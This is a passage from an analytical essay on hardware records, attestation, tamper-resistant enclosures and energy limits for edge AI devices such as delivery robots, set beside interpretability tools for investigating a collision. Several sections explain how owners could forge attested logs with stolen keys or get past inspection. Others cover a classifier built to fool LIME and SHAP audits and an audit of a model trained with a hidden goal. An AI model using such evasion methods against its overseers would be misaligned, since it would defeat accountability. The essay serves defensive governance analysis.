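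The delivery company, by contrast, has its robots in its own depot every night, and their records may decide whether it pays for an accident. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it shows which code a chip is running but not where the chip is or who has access to it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

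### Four grades of attacker

Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Edge devices need a fourth grade at the bottom, the careless owner, because ordinary people own them in large numbers and will damage or neglect many of them without meaning to. Applied to the robot, the grades look like this:

| Attacker | What they might do | The log must | Tracing must | The energy limit must |
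|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Let the battery die, skip updates, use an unofficial repair shop | Survive power cuts and show gaps | Cope with replaced boards and missed updates | Remember its count |
| Commercial cheat | Replace software, swap parts, buy a ready-made kit | Expose edits and restored old copies | Reject one robot posing as another | Refuse unsigned firmware and reveal rewiring |
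| Skilled laboratory | Extract keys from a few chips | Confine the loss to those robots | Confine false identities to those robots | Make each bypass cost more than it earns |
| State | Do all of this, or alter chips at the factory | Agree with evidence from outside the robot | Agree with other parties' records | Pass checks on randomly chosen chips |

Which defences work depends on the attacker's motive as well as skill. A delivery company needs its permit, so it will want to cheat without anyone noticing. Petrie and Aarne expect a company in that position to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. Larger conspiracies do happen, and Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees took part. A thief who wants a stolen robot's computer doesn't mind leaving traces,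 so only a defence that makes the computer useless will deter the theft.

### Enclave breaches in 2025 and 2026

Four breaches show how much depends on the guarded building:

- In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from server chips. It needed physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, and Intel and AMD class such attacks as outside what their enclaves are meant to withstand.
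- Battering RAM, also from 2025, exposed enclave secrets. It too needed physical access and falls into the excluded class.
- Researchers obtained the root attestation secret of AMD's first chips with SEV-SNP through firmware flaws, according to Asad and colleagues, and could then forge reports from those chips.
- In 2026, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in some encrypted connections that rely on attestation, which could let an outsider read the traffic. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that the better-designed connections fail only if a key has already leaked, which would normally take physical access.

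AMD's current firmware partly addresses this by checking the memory when the server starts and including the result in the attestation. Sakurai doesn't expect a full fix soon because it would require new memory-encryption hardware. Intel once sold consumer chips that resisted this class of attack but discontinued the feature, partly because it was slow.

This evidence comes from data-centre chips. EmLog and OmniLog ran on boards with Arm's TrustZone, which does not by itself encrypt the protected memory. There is no obvious reason to expect a cheap edge chip to resist attacks by its owner better than an expensive server chip does.

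### What a stolen attestation key ruins

If the company had a robot's attestation key, it could run an imitation of the robot on a laptop. The imitation would attest that it was running the approved logging program, then give the inspector a false log showing no incident. The company still couldn't change anything covered by a hash that the city had already received. But if the last hash arrived at noon and the collision happened at two, the company could forge everything logged after noon, including the record of the collision.

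Tracing has a similar weakness. A robot running release 13 could report release 12, and a depot could sign training records for footage it never used. If every robot of one model shares a key, stealing it once would also leave honest companies unable to prove that their records are genuine.

An energy limit depends less on this key. The circuit that stops the chip doesn't use it, and the chip checks new allowances with the issuing authority's public key, which a thief can't use to issue them. The company could falsely attest that the limit was working, but to use more energy it would still have to alter the hardware, one robot at a time. Stealing the authority's signing key would be more dangerous, because the thief could then issue allowances to every chip that accepts the authority's signature.

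### A separate chip for the keys

One defence is to remove the keys from the main processor. O'Gara and colleagues describe small, separate modules that only store keys, encrypt, sign and check signatures. Bank cards and phone SIMs contain similar chips. Because the modules do so little, designers can examine them thoroughly and may be able to prove that certain kinds of attack on them are impossible. The keys also stay out of the main memory, which the attacks of 2025 compromised.

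The module has to be large enough to hold its own defences. Ansari thinks the 40,000 transistors in each of Petrie's security blocks leave little room for defences against attackers who measure or disturb the chip. A robot maker might do better with one well-protected module than with hundreds of tiny ones, although that module would be a single point of failure.

Edge devices are easier to protect physically than AI accelerators. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research on protecting hardware concerns smart cards and small microcontrollers, while AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts and are hard to seal. Any enclosure around Nvidia's B200 has to let out up to 1,200 W of heat, whereas the robot's 10 W chip could sit in a closed metal box.

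### Enclosures that erase the keys

Petrie and Aarne propose such a box for data-centre accelerators as part of FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A trusted processor checks how the accelerator is used, and a secure enclosure protects both. In its strongest form, the enclosure would work roughly like this:

1. A fine mesh of conductors runs through the walls, and a circuit keeps measuring its electrical properties.
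2. Cutting or opening the wall changes the measurement.
3. The circuit erases the keys, ideally within milliseconds.
4. If the aim is to prevent later misuse, the circuit also disables the chip permanently.

The sensors need a battery to keep working when the device is off. A battery-free alternative is to derive the key from the mesh's unique electrical properties, so that a damaged enclosure no longer produces the right key. However, deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

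Falls and rain can set off a robot's tamper alarm. If one enclosure in 10,000 raised a false alarm each month, a million devices would produce 100 a month. Permanently disabling the chip in response would punish owners who had done nothing wrong, and it would be reckless in a heart implant or in a robot halfway across a road. For these devices, a better response is to erase the signing key, so that nobody accepts their new records, and keep the braking or pacing working.

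Erasing keys can also help a company hide evidence. If the enclave has sealed the log under a key that is erased when someone drills into the box, the company can make an incriminating log unreadable by drilling. The enclave should therefore encrypt each block so that the city can also read it, using the city's public key. Tampering would then stop the robot from signing new entries, but the old ones would stay readable.

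Tamper protection must also cover the connections between components, since a sealed processor is little use if someone can replace the camera. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each checks the other's identity and won't work with a part it doesn't recognize. Even a legitimate repair shop would then need permission to fit a new camera.

### What certification levels cover

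A city can't test every design itself, so it would probably rely on laboratories. FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. For physical protection, level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, level 3 also requires the module to respond when someone opens a cover, and level 4 requires protection on all sides and against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale at level 4 in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

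Level 4 would be excessive for a doorbell. PSA Certified, an industry scheme for connected devices, has cheaper levels, but only the upper ones test resistance to physical attack. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" may not realise that the lower levels omit this test.

A certificate also covers only the module that the laboratory tested, not the camera wired to it. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to retest existing security parts for AI governance, because the parts' designers had other attackers in mind and a successful attack could now be worth much more.

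### One key per device, and a way to cancel it

Suppose a laboratory charges €20,000 to extract a key. If 1,000 robots share that key, forging their records costs €20 a robot. If each robot has its own key, the company must pay €20 million to forge the records of all 1,000. Individual keys limit the damage from each extraction to one robot's records, but they don't make any chip harder to attack.

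O'Gara and colleagues add that varied designs and frequent replacement limit the damage from a design flaw. They assume that AI accelerators last about three years, so attackers must regularly start again. Cars and implants stay in use much longer, which gives attackers more time.

Once the city learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key by adding it to a list of keys that inspectors no longer accept. This works even for an offline robot, because the check happens on the inspector's machine. Finding out when the key was stolen is harder. If the city discovers in June that someone may have had the key since March, three months of records become doubtful, including true ones. Hashes that reached the city before March still protect the earlier entries.

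Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, adds an endorsement from a named organisation. The organisation reads the unique identity number in a chip's manufacturer-backed evidence and signs a certificate containing that number. A verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks that the number in the chip's evidence matches the one in the certificate. An attacker who steals a key from a server at home can't use it to impersonate a server in the organisation's data centre, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the home server. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

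The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on two Intel enclaves. Sakurai also tested AMD's design and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, though the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't reach the endorsed machine, so it would suit the servers where delivery companies combine their training updates. It gives little assurance about a robot if the company under suspicion is also the one endorsing it. The city could adapt the idea by inspecting each robot's seals and issuing a certificate that expires after six months. At 20 minutes a visit, inspecting 1,000 robots twice a year would take about 667 hours, or roughly four months of one technician's time.

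The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of chip locations, is closer to this. Sakurai describes its registration as costly because it always requires a majority vote and can require members to visit a machine in person. For devices on the street, somebody probably has to pay for that visit.

### Is tamper evidence enough for devices sold by the million?

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof. For companies and non-state groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. States can defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but opening thousands of chips one by one is implausibly expensive, so inspectors need only a good chance of finding traces of tampering. Ansari's model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses seals and inspections to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material.

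The argument works well for a fleet. Suppose the city opens 50 of the company's 1,000 robots each year, chosen at random, and always recognises tampering in the robots it opens. If the company has altered 100 robots, the city has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one that year. The chance is 40% if ten are altered and 5% if only one is. Even if inspectors missed the tampering in half of the altered robots they opened, they would still have about a 92% chance of detecting at least one of the 100. If more robots go missing than a normal rate of loss would explain, the city should count the excess against the company.

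The penalty has to reflect the odds of being caught. If bypassing the energy limit earns €2,000 per robot each year and an inspector sees 5% of the robots, the fine per altered robot must exceed €40,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Withdrawing the whole fleet's permit is a stronger threat, because a company that altered ten robots would earn €20,000 a year at a 40% risk of losing its business.

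Inspection works much less well for home cameras. Suppose a million households own one camera each and 2% have altered it. Inspecting 10,000 cameras would find about 200 of the altered ones and leave 19,800 in use. Few people would welcome an inspector into their home, and households have less to lose if caught because each owns one camera rather than a fleet.

Mass sale does make it easier to detect tampering at the factory, which Ansari considers the most serious threat from states because it can affect a whole production run. An inspector can buy cameras anonymously in shops and have a laboratory compare their chips with the published design. If 1% of the cameras contain an altered chip, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The laboratory still has to recognise the alteration, which O'Gara and colleagues say is getting harder as chips become more complex.

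Ansari's claim that physical attacks don't scale holds for laboratory work on individual chips, but someone can turn a simpler attack into a cheap product and sell it to thousands of owners. European lorry drivers have been able to buy such products for years.

### Sealed recorders in lorries

The EU's digital tachograph is probably the closest thing to a large field trial of an enclave log held by the people it is meant to check. The EU has long required most lorries and coaches to carry a tachograph, which records driving and rest times so that police can check for overtired drivers. Vehicles registered since May 2006 have needed a digital one. A sensor near the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a unit in the cab, which stores the record and copies it to the driver's personal smart card. Approved workshops calibrate and seal the equipment.

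The European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011) describes the digital tachograph as providing a "tamper-proof way of recording driving data", but it also includes several pages on how people tamper with it. In 2007 and 2008, officers found about 300,000 recording-equipment offences in nine million roadside checks, or roughly 3%. British authorities informally reported fraud or manipulation in 10% to 20% of their checks. Officers often pick suspicious vehicles, so neither figure gives the rate for all lorries. The Commission assumed that 2% of the fleet was in breach and put this at 45,000 vehicles, but 2% of the six million vehicles with tachographs would be 120,000.

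The motive was financial. Staff made up 30% to 40% of a haulier's operating costs, so a firm that ignored rest times could undercut its rivals.

Little of the tachograph fraud seems to have involved breaking the encryption. Police organisations attributed about 40% of the fraud to misuse of driver cards, such as borrowing a colleague's card or obtaining a second one by reporting the first lost. They attributed around 30% of tachograph offences to products that interfere with the sensor. Seals had no common minimum standard, some were easy to forge, and fakes were sold online. Some workshops were dishonest too. An estimated 30% of the old network had a record of fraud, and authorities tried to exclude those workshops when choosing which ones would handle the digital tachograph.

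This suggests that the robot's camera, the supervisor's login and the repair shop should be protected as carefully as the enclave. A city that certified the chip but neglected the people who install it would be repeating an expensive mistake.

The EU changed the design in stages. Rules adopted in 2009 required better resistance to magnetic interference and a second, independent source of information about the vehicle's movement. The "smart" tachograph became compulsory in newly registered vehicles in June 2019, 13 years after the first digital version. It added satellite positioning and a short-range radio link that lets officers read selected data from a passing lorry and use it to decide whether to stop the vehicle. Later rules required international hauliers to replace older units in vehicles already on the road.

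### Speed limiters and exhaust filters

Heavy lorries and buses in the EU must also have speed limiters, which have drawn less concern about tampering. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013) found that the people interviewed did not consider fraud a problem, although literature from outside the EU described it as one. All the member states that replied to its survey checked vehicles regularly, mostly at the roadside or in yearly tests. Interviews are weak evidence about fraud because successful fraud goes unnoticed.

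The evaluation used a model to estimate that the limiters prevent about 50 deaths a year, but Transport & Mobility Leuven found no clear effect in the sparse historical data on speeds and accidents. Police can easily spot a lorry whose limiter isn't working by using a radar gun. A robot chip's energy use isn't visible from outside, so an energy limit would need a sealed meter that inspectors could read.

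Vehicle exhaust controls show what can happen without checks. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports that the EU had no provision for testing vehicles for defective or manipulated nitrogen oxide and diesel particulate filters. Between 1% and 45% of vehicles had defective emission controls or exceeded the exhaust limits, depending on the country and the method of checking. Some of those controls had worn out, and the wide range mostly reflects how little is known about tampering when nobody looks for it.

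### Cryptography that the chip can't replace

The tachograph's rules also provided no way to replace aging cryptography, a problem that better seals couldn't fix. By 2010, some of the device's security methods were weaker than certifiers required, which threatened the approval of new equipment.

AI chips could have the same problem at a deeper level. The root of trust usually uses a fixed procedure to check the signature on the first piece of software. The maker can update later software, but the chip checks those updates with the same procedure. Anyone who learns to forge that type of signature can load their own firmware on every chip that relies on it, without stealing a key or opening a device. A signed update can't reliably fix this, because the chip can't distinguish the maker's update from the attacker's.

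In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two AI companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, so the maker of a car or camera can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect its own signature check. A car sold this year may still be on the road in 2040, whereas a company can change its servers' software in months.

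Newer algorithms aren't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a chip maker that had already built HAWK into its silicon would have been unable to replace it in those chips.

A maker can build in two unrelated signature checks and require both to pass, so that an attacker has to break two algorithms. One could be a hash-based signature, whose security depends only on the hash function. These signatures are large, at least 7,856 bytes in one US standard compared with 64 for a common older type. The size hardly matters for a check at start-up, but a robot that signed a log block every second would produce 679 MB of signatures a day instead of 5.5 MB. ML-DSA, another of the newer US standards, would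 produce about 209 MB, so the robot could use different algorithms for start-up and logging.

Old logs also need protection. If a signature scheme fails in 2030, someone could forge a log dated 2027 and give it a valid signature. Inspectors could still detect the forgery by comparing it with a hash of the genuine log that the city received in 2027, as long as the hash function remained sound. They should therefore keep the hashes for as long as a dispute might arise, and rehash the stored logs with a newer function before the old one weakens.

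The remaining option is to put the cryptography in a module that a technician can replace, as a phone owner replaces a SIM. This suits a car or a robot better than an implant, where replacement would require surgery. However, the operator could also unplug the module. The maker would have to pair each module with its board, and the city would need a record of every replacement, signed by a workshop it has reason to trust.

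## What can hardware records and limits show that post hoc interpretability cannot, and the reverse?

Suppose the delivery robot's log is genuine, with its seals intact and no keys stolen. It records that at 2.50 pm the camera sent a frame containing a man in a wheelchair, and the detector gave him a pedestrian score of 0.41. The robot brakes only above 0.5, so it drove into him. The log doesn't explain why the score was 0.41. To find out, an investigator has to examine the detector itself, using the methods that Kashif and colleagues hope regulators can rely on less.

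### What the main methods need

Feature attribution divides the credit or blame for an output among the parts of the input. To explain a model's score for a picture, LIME, a widely used version, hides random parts of the picture, reruns the model on each altered copy and fits a much simpler model to the resulting scores. *A Survey on Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (2023) gives decision trees and linear models as examples of the simpler model. A linear model gives each part of the picture a weight, and a large positive weight means the score tended to be higher when that part was visible.

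SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payment among people who worked together. Suppose the investigator splits the man into two parts, his upper body and the wheels, and blurs whichever part is meant to be absent. The detector might then give these scores:

- neither part visible: 0.10
- upper body only: 0.60
- wheels only: 0.20
- both: 0.41

Adding the upper body raises the score by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.21 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.355. Adding the wheels raises the score by 0.10 if they come first and lowers it by 0.19 if they come second, which averages −0.045. The two values sum to 0.31, the difference between 0.10 and 0.41.

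With the wheels blurred, the detector scored the man 0.60, and the robot would have braked. The wheels' Shapley value of −0.045 looks negligible because it averages a case where the wheels help with one where they hurt. An investigator who saw only the two Shapley values could easily miss the effect of blurring the wheels, which is the most useful clue.

Testing every combination of two parts takes four runs of the model. With twenty parts it would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million, so practical versions of SHAP test only a sample. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Singh and Roy, 2026) puts LIME at more than 1,000 runs per explanation and SHAP at thousands. Neither method needs access to the weights, but the model must stay the same between runs. A robot that learns in use could change its weights while processing 1,000 partly blurred images of a wheelchair,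 so the investigator would have to switch learning off first.

A saliency map shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. Software calculates this for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, which takes only two or three times as much computation as an ordinary run but requires the weights. A related method, Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's late layers, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid. If a picture 224 pixels wide has become a grid of 7 by 7, each square covers 32 by 32 pixels. A distant man in a wheelchair might fit inside one square, and the map couldn't separate him from the wheels.

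Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce. A **probe** is a simple classifier that tests for one chosen concept in them. To build a probe for wheelchairs, the investigator would run the detector on labelled pictures with and without wheelchairs, then find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. Using the probe then takes almost no computation. However, a positive result shows only that the activations contained the information, and later layers may have ignored it.

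A probe requires someone to choose the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and someone then has to work out what each feature means. For language models, "lenses" turn the activity at a middle layer into a list of related words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a recent lens that needs only one matrix per layer, but presents it as preliminary work.

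The most readable results come from a method that Anthropic published in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the language model under study. One copy, V, learns to describe an activation h in words. The other, R, learns to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training makes the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original by reducing

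loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The evaluated versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The method relies on the model's ability to write, so it wouldn't transfer directly to a pedestrian detector, which doesn't generate text.

| Method | Access needed | Work for each explanation | Preparation for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Over 1,000 runs | None |
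| SHAP | Inputs and outputs | Thousands of runs | None |
| Saliency map or Grad-CAM | Weights and activations | One run forwards and one backwards | None |
| Probe | Activations | Almost nothing beyond the original run | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | One small extra network | Training on many activations |
| Description in words | Weights and activations | About 500 words or word fragments per activation | Training two copies of the model |

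All of these methods explain the model the investigator has, so the investigator needs the version that was running at 2.50 pm. The methods in the last three rows also depend on preparation that may go out of date when the model changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tools carried over well between versions of one model, but they did not study this carefully.

The robot may run a version of the detector compiled for its chip with 8-bit numbers, while the investigator calculates a saliency map on a server from the original, more precise weights. The map then describes a slightly different model from the one on the robot. The investigator should run both versions on the saved frame and check that both give about 0.41.

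### How reliable are the explanations?

Doubts about attribution methods date back to at least 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some popular kinds of saliency map hardly changed. Those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately biased classifier that recognised the artificial inputs used by LIME and SHAP and gave unbiased answers to them, so the explanations missed the bias. A robot maker could use the same trick in a detector submitted for approval, and a hash would confirm that the detector had not changed since approval but would not reveal the trick.

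Researchers now often test a heat map by changing the parts of the picture it marks as important and checking how the model's score changes. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* on a model that classifies skin lesions. They divide each picture into 196 patches, rank the patches by their importance on the heat map, and blur them in 20 steps, starting with the most important. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. They also start with a fully blurred picture and restore the patches in the same order, which should make the score rise quickly. Checking one map both ways takes about 40 more runs of the model.

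These tests are useful but imperfect. A half-blurred street is unlike anything the detector saw in training, so its score may fall simply because the picture looks strange. Dehghani and colleagues also check whether a map stays similar when the picture changes slightly, but they leave it to later work to ask whether medical experts find the explanations useful.

The most thorough recent evidence concerns language models in data centres. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An investigator would like to trace the robot's 0.41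 to a problem in the training footage in a similar way.

The same method also produces false details. Its description of a passage about a royal dynasty might include a king the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore trust the general theme more than the specifics, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text, and check their conclusions in other ways. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a model planning a rhyme, converted the edited description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

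They also set AI agents to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Agents with the descriptions could find the root cause without seeing any training data, but the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any of the conditions tested.

In response to results like these, Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that it would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This work includes investigating incidents, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable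 enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier.

An explanation of this quality can help the city decide what to test next, but it is probably too weak on its own to support a finding of negligence.

### Can people understand a spiking network?

Kashif and colleagues think the problem is much worse for neuromorphic chips. They predict that a heat map of what a spiking network attended to would be "unintelligible in human time". Instead of feature attribution, they want to analyse the network as a system that changes over time, including the patterns its activity tends to settle into, how its neurons synchronise, and how large a disturbance it can absorb. They do not do this analysis themselves.

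Software can reduce the activity of small spiking networks to something that people can use, which matters more than whether the raw activity is readable. The raw activity is unreadable because a million neurons that each fire ten times a second produce ten million spikes a second. A conventional network's activations are unreadable too, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say of the ones they study.

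One example is Spike Activation Maps, an earlier method that *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) discusses. The method gives more weight to neurons that fire in quick succession and produces an ordinary heat map without working backwards through the network. *Rare Events, Real Signals* itself measures how strongly neurons in one layer fire together with neurons in the next, which is closer to the analysis Kashif and colleagues want.

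Conventional saliency maps also work on spiking networks. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) applies them, along with a profile of when the neurons fired, to a network that detects financial fraud. But a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so a tiny change to the input usually makes no difference. Training software generally gets around this by replacing the sudden jump with a smooth curve when it calculates gradients, and a saliency map calculated that way partly reflects the choice of curve.

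In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) write the whole network as a set of true-or-false statements, which is possible because each neuron either fires or stays silent at each step. They then use a logic solver to search for a set of pixels whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever the other pixels are.

For example, a neuron might fire when at least two of its three inputs, A, B and C, are on. If all three are on, A and B together explain the result, because the neuron would have fired even without C. Kar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. It guarantees that an explanation never includes a completely irrelevant pixel, and SHAP offers no such guarantee. But the time a logic solver needs can grow extremely fast with the size of the network, so the method may be far too slow for a street scene.

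The claim that people can't understand spiking activity is too strong. Kashif and colleagues list the all-or-nothing nature of spikes as one of the obstacles to explanation, but according to Kar and colleagues, this property makes an exact explanation possible.

The claim is more convincing for chips that keep learning. The fraud detector and the digit recogniser were both trained networks that researchers could run repeatedly. If an analogue chip has changed its weights since the collision, the investigator may have no faithful copy to examine. Recording the spikes would help, but at 8 bytes each, ten million spikes a second would take up 2.4 GB in 30 seconds. A digital chip could avoid most of this storage by recreating the spikes from the saved input and the logged weight changes. Analogue or digital, a chip that keeps learning needs better hardware records than an ordinary one before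 anyone can start to explain its decisions.

### What an explanation costs on a small device

The robot's detector uses 1 J per frame and processes ten frames a second. On that chip, a LIME explanation with 1,000 runs would take 100 seconds and use 1,000 J. Five hundred explanations would reach the daily energy limit of 500,000 J, and the detector couldn't process new frames while they ran. Explaining every frame from a single day would take the chip 1,000 days.

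Recording a decision takes far less time and energy than explaining it. Shepherd and colleagues measured 0.056 milliseconds for one authentication tag on EmLog's board. Even if that board drew the robot's full 10 W, the tag would use about 0.0006 J, and the explanation nearly two million times as much. A fairer comparison includes the signature, encryption and storage, which bring the time to about 1.8 milliseconds per entry. The explanation takes about 55,000 times as long as that.

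Some explanations use much less energy than LIME's. A saliency map would use 2 or 3 J, but many edge AI chips can't produce one because they can only run a model forwards, so they can't calculate how each pixel affected the score. A probe would use a tiny fraction of a joule.

Descriptions in words are at the other extreme of energy use. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, which would use about 210 J at the energy per token that Liao and colleagues measured for a small language model on a Raspberry Pi with an AI chip. Describing the activations behind every token of a 120-token answer would use about 25,000 J. No edge device could train the tool that writes the descriptions. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 16 H100s for a day and a half, in addition to the preparatory training.

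Measurements from real edge devices are scarce. Dehghani and colleagues observe that studies of explanations on such devices often give little information about the computation required, and their own work uses estimates rather than tests on a physical microcontroller. Singh and Roy timed explanations on small computers, including the Raspberry Pi 4B and Nvidia's Jetson Nano. On-device explanations averaged 127 milliseconds, which would come to about 1.3 J on the robot's chip. That average probably reflects the methods that need less computation. A method that runs the model a thousand times in 127 milliseconds would have about an eighth of a millisecond for each run, which seems too fast for an image model on a Raspberry Pi.

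Singh and Roy reduced the average to 42 milliseconds by storing explanations on nearby servers and reusing them for similar inputs. Their system found a suitable stored explanation 72% of the time. It checks some stored explanations, such as those made for an older version of the model, by running the model on 15 altered inputs. They report that this catches 95.5% of the invalid ones.

That may be a good way to help a factory worker understand why a machine rejected a part. It would be a poor way to investigate the collision, because the man in the wheelchair deserves an explanation of the frame that showed him, and most of the explanations would have come from a different frame.

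The robot has to record every decision as it happens, because nobody knows in advance which one will matter, but it doesn't have to compute explanations on the street. An investigator needs explanations for only a few decisions and can produce them weeks later on a server, where 1,000 runs of a small detector take little time. This works only if the robot saved the frame it used for each of those decisions and someone kept the version of the model that was running.

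### One collision, six questions

The investigator's questions about the collision divide fairly cleanly between the two kinds of tool.

| Question | Hardware features | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | Hash in the log, backed by attestation | No answer |
| What did it receive? | Frame hash and saved video | No answer |
| Did the limits hold? | Energy count, limits in force and motor records | No answer |
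| Why did it score the man 0.41? | No answer, but the records allow a replay | Candidate reasons |
| Would it do so again? | An exact repeat of this case | Ideas for which other cases to test |
| Are other robots affected? | A list of robots running the same release | Ideas about which other releases share the fault |

**Which model ran?** The log entry contains the hash of release 12. The investigator gets the maker's copy of release 12, hashes it and confirms that the hashes match. Without this check, the company could hand over a better detector, and the heat maps would accurately explain the wrong model. Interpretability alone can't expose the substitution. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both verifiable audits and the verification of model properties as unsolved, and a hash solves only the problem of identifying the model.

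The bump sensor caused the robot to save the last 30 seconds of video, which shows what its camera received. The saved frame matches its hash, the lens is clean, and the man is clearly visible. If mud had obscured most of the picture, the investigation could have ended here without anyone examining the model.

Next, the investigator runs release 12 on the saved frame and gets 0.41, as logged. This replay also checks the log. If it had given 0.86, the investigator would suspect that the company's software had sent the enclave a false score, or that the record lacked something, such as information carried over from earlier frames.

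**Did the limits hold?** The log might show that the robot was close to its daily energy ceiling and had cut its frame rate from 10 to 3.75 per second. It should have slowed down to match, but the motor records show that it was still travelling at 6 km/h. At the normal frame rate, the next frame might have arrived in time and scored 0.7. The main fault would then lie in the link between the energy limit and the speed control, and even an accurate heat map of the 0.41 frame could draw attention away from it.

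If the frame rate was normal, the log can't explain why the detector scored the man 0.41, and the investigator turns to interpretability. The earlier test with the blurred wheels suggests that the detector treats a person with wheels as less like a pedestrian. But blurring also removed the man's legs, which were in front of the wheels, and the blur itself could have affected the score. The investigator could edit the picture in other ways, for example by putting the same man on a park bench or replacing the wheelchair with a pram. If the score falls only when there are wheels, that explanation becomes much more credible. A probe could add evidence. If it finds a clear sign of a wheelchair in the middle layers, the detector picked up the wheelchair but used that information wrongly.

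**Would it do so again?** On a chip with no randomness, release 12 will score the same frame 0.41 every time, but the robot will never meet that exact frame again, so the investigator needs a test with many different wheelchairs, streets and kinds of weather. If a corrected detector recognises the person in all 300 independent test scenes, the city can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of scenes like those. Interpretability can help choose the scenes. For example, if wheels are the suspected cause, the test should include mobility scooters and people pushing bicycles.

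**Are other robots affected?** The transparency log lists every robot that last reported running release 12, so the city can suspend them the same afternoon, before anyone has an explanation. Release 13 has a different hash but may have learned the same mistake from the same footage. The log can't show whether it did, so someone has to test release 13 for the suspected fault. Otherwise, the city could wrongly assume the newer robots are safe.

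### Do the hardware features reduce reliance on interpretability?

The records can answer the first three questions, whether the robot ran an unapproved release, whether its camera was covered and whether its brakes failed, without any theory of how the detector works. A city could also set rules that never require an explanation, such as withdrawing the permit of any company whose robots run unapproved software. This part of the claim by Kashif and colleagues seems sound, although it assumes that people were using interpretability for such questions, and a heat map is a poor way to find out which software a robot was running.

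The energy ceiling contributes least. It can stop runaway computation without anyone understanding the model, but the collision took only a single frame, which used 1 J to process.

The hardware features don't replace interpretability for explaining why a model produced an output. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kashif and colleagues cite research showing that audits based only on inputs and outputs can miss failures that appear only inside the model, and they call for a new kind of interpretability for neuromorphic chips. An enclave log seems unlikely to fill that role, since it stores mostly inputs and outputs.

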